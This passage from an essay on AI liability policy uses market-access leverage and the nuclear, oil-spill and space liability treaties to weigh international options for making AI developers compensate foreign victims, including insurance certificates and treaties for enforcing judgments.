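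The threat of being shut out of a country's market can be much stronger than the threat of damages. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in annual revenue and gets 5% of it, or $500 million, from one country. If a fifth of that $500 million is profit, the developer earns $100 million a year there. If the country makes the $30 million safeguard a condition of sale, the developer is better off buying it than leaving, even if victims in that country could never collect damages.

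Italy's privacy regulator has restricted foreign AI companies several times. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. In January 2025 the regulator ordered a similar restriction on the Chinese company DeepSeek, which replied that European law did not apply to it. Italians could still download DeepSeek's open models. A developer can also decide that a market isn't worth the trouble, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some new models from the EU. Withholding a model may protect Europeans, but it doesn't protect people elsewhere.

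### Treaties for reactors, tankers and satellites

Other dangerous industries have international liability rules, and each answers the problem differently.

| Regime | Who is liable | Limit | Money behind it | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Convention on nuclear accidents (1960, since revised) | The reactor's operator, without proof of fault | At least €700 million from the operator | €500 million from the operator's country and €300 million from members jointly | China, which is also outside the similar Vienna Convention |
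| Oil-spill conventions (1969 and 1971, revised 1992) | The tanker's owner, without proof of fault | About $120 million for the largest ships | Funds that oil importers pay for, raising the total to about $1 billion in countries that join every layer | The United States, which has its own law |
| Space Liability Convention (1972) | The launching state, without proof of fault for damage on the ground | None | None | No major launching country |

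The nuclear conventions direct all claims to the operator and to the courts of the country where the accident happened, so victims don't need to work out which supplier was careless. Victims can use the conventions only if their own country and the operator's belong to linked treaties. The Soviet Union belonged to none when Chernobyl's reactor exploded in 1986, and it paid nothing to the countries where the fallout landed.

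The oil spill conventions deal best with defendants who have no local assets. A large tanker can't enter a member state's port without a certificate of insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. Member states must also enforce one another's judgments. An owner in Panama therefore pays for cover before any spill. But the conventions limit payments. After the *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, about €170 million was available for losses of roughly €1 billion.

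The space convention is the only one of these regimes that makes governments themselves liable, so state immunity does not block claims. But victims depend on their own government to claim for them through diplomacy. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada asked for C$6 million and accepted C$3 million. The US government may have to pay for damage from a private company's launch, which gives it a reason to check the company, and it requires launch companies to carry insurance.

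Tran thinks several of these features could carry over to AI, including strict liability, a single responsible party and shared funds. The single responsible party is the hardest to transfer. A reactor has one operator with an expensive plant, while an AI system may involve a developer in one country, a host in another and a start-up in a third. If a treaty made the start-up responsible, the start-up often couldn't pay. A treaty would also have to define an AI incident. The Paris Convention generally gives victims ten years to claim for property damage and, in its revised form, thirty for injuries, but gradual harms such as biased decisions have no clear starting date. High minimum payments could shut out poorer countries, and a publicly financed fund could leave taxpayers with the losses while companies kept the profits.

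Tran mentions one model that has worked in countries with weak courts. An international scheme compensated people injured by Covid-19 vaccines without requiring them to prove fault. Governments accepted public financing because they urgently needed the vaccines. Tran doubts that this argument for public financing applies to commercial AI.

I think the tanker certificate is the most useful of these precedents for AI. Countries could refuse market access to any developer without proof of insurance, without needing agreement from the developer's home government. But this wouldn't work for open-weight models, which people can download even if the developer has no market access. Insurers also now offer much less cover than the losses from the catastrophes a treaty would be meant to address.

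### A treaty for enforcing judgments

As a less ambitious option, Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's liability judgments. To improve on the Hague Convention, such a treaty would have to cover injuries wherever they happen and include the countries where the main developers keep their assets.

A treaty would not need every country to join. Suppose allies of the developer's home country suffer 40% of the harm, and a treaty lets their victims recover 40% of their losses. The safeguard then saves the developer $16 million on top of the $20 million it saves at home, so the developer buys it. The remaining 40% of the harm falls on countries outside the treaty, which also benefit if the developer puts the safeguard in every copy.

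The United States would gain less from such a treaty than most of its allies. Because so many of the leading developers are American, the treaty would mainly expose American companies to foreign courts. In return, the United States would most want access to Chinese companies' assets, and Tran's point about rivalry applies most strongly to a bargain with China. Countries would also disagree about punitive damages, so Weil's proposal to charge developers for near misses might not work across borders.

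A treaty could settle which courts hear a case, require developers to hand over evidence and make awards enforceable abroad. Member states could also waive their immunity for specified harms, though they would be least willing to do so for military and intelligence systems. A treaty could not make a developer pay more than it has, or identify the developer of a model whose origin is unknown. It also could not bind countries that refuse to join, and developers there would have to consider harm to people abroad only if they wanted to sell to foreign customers.
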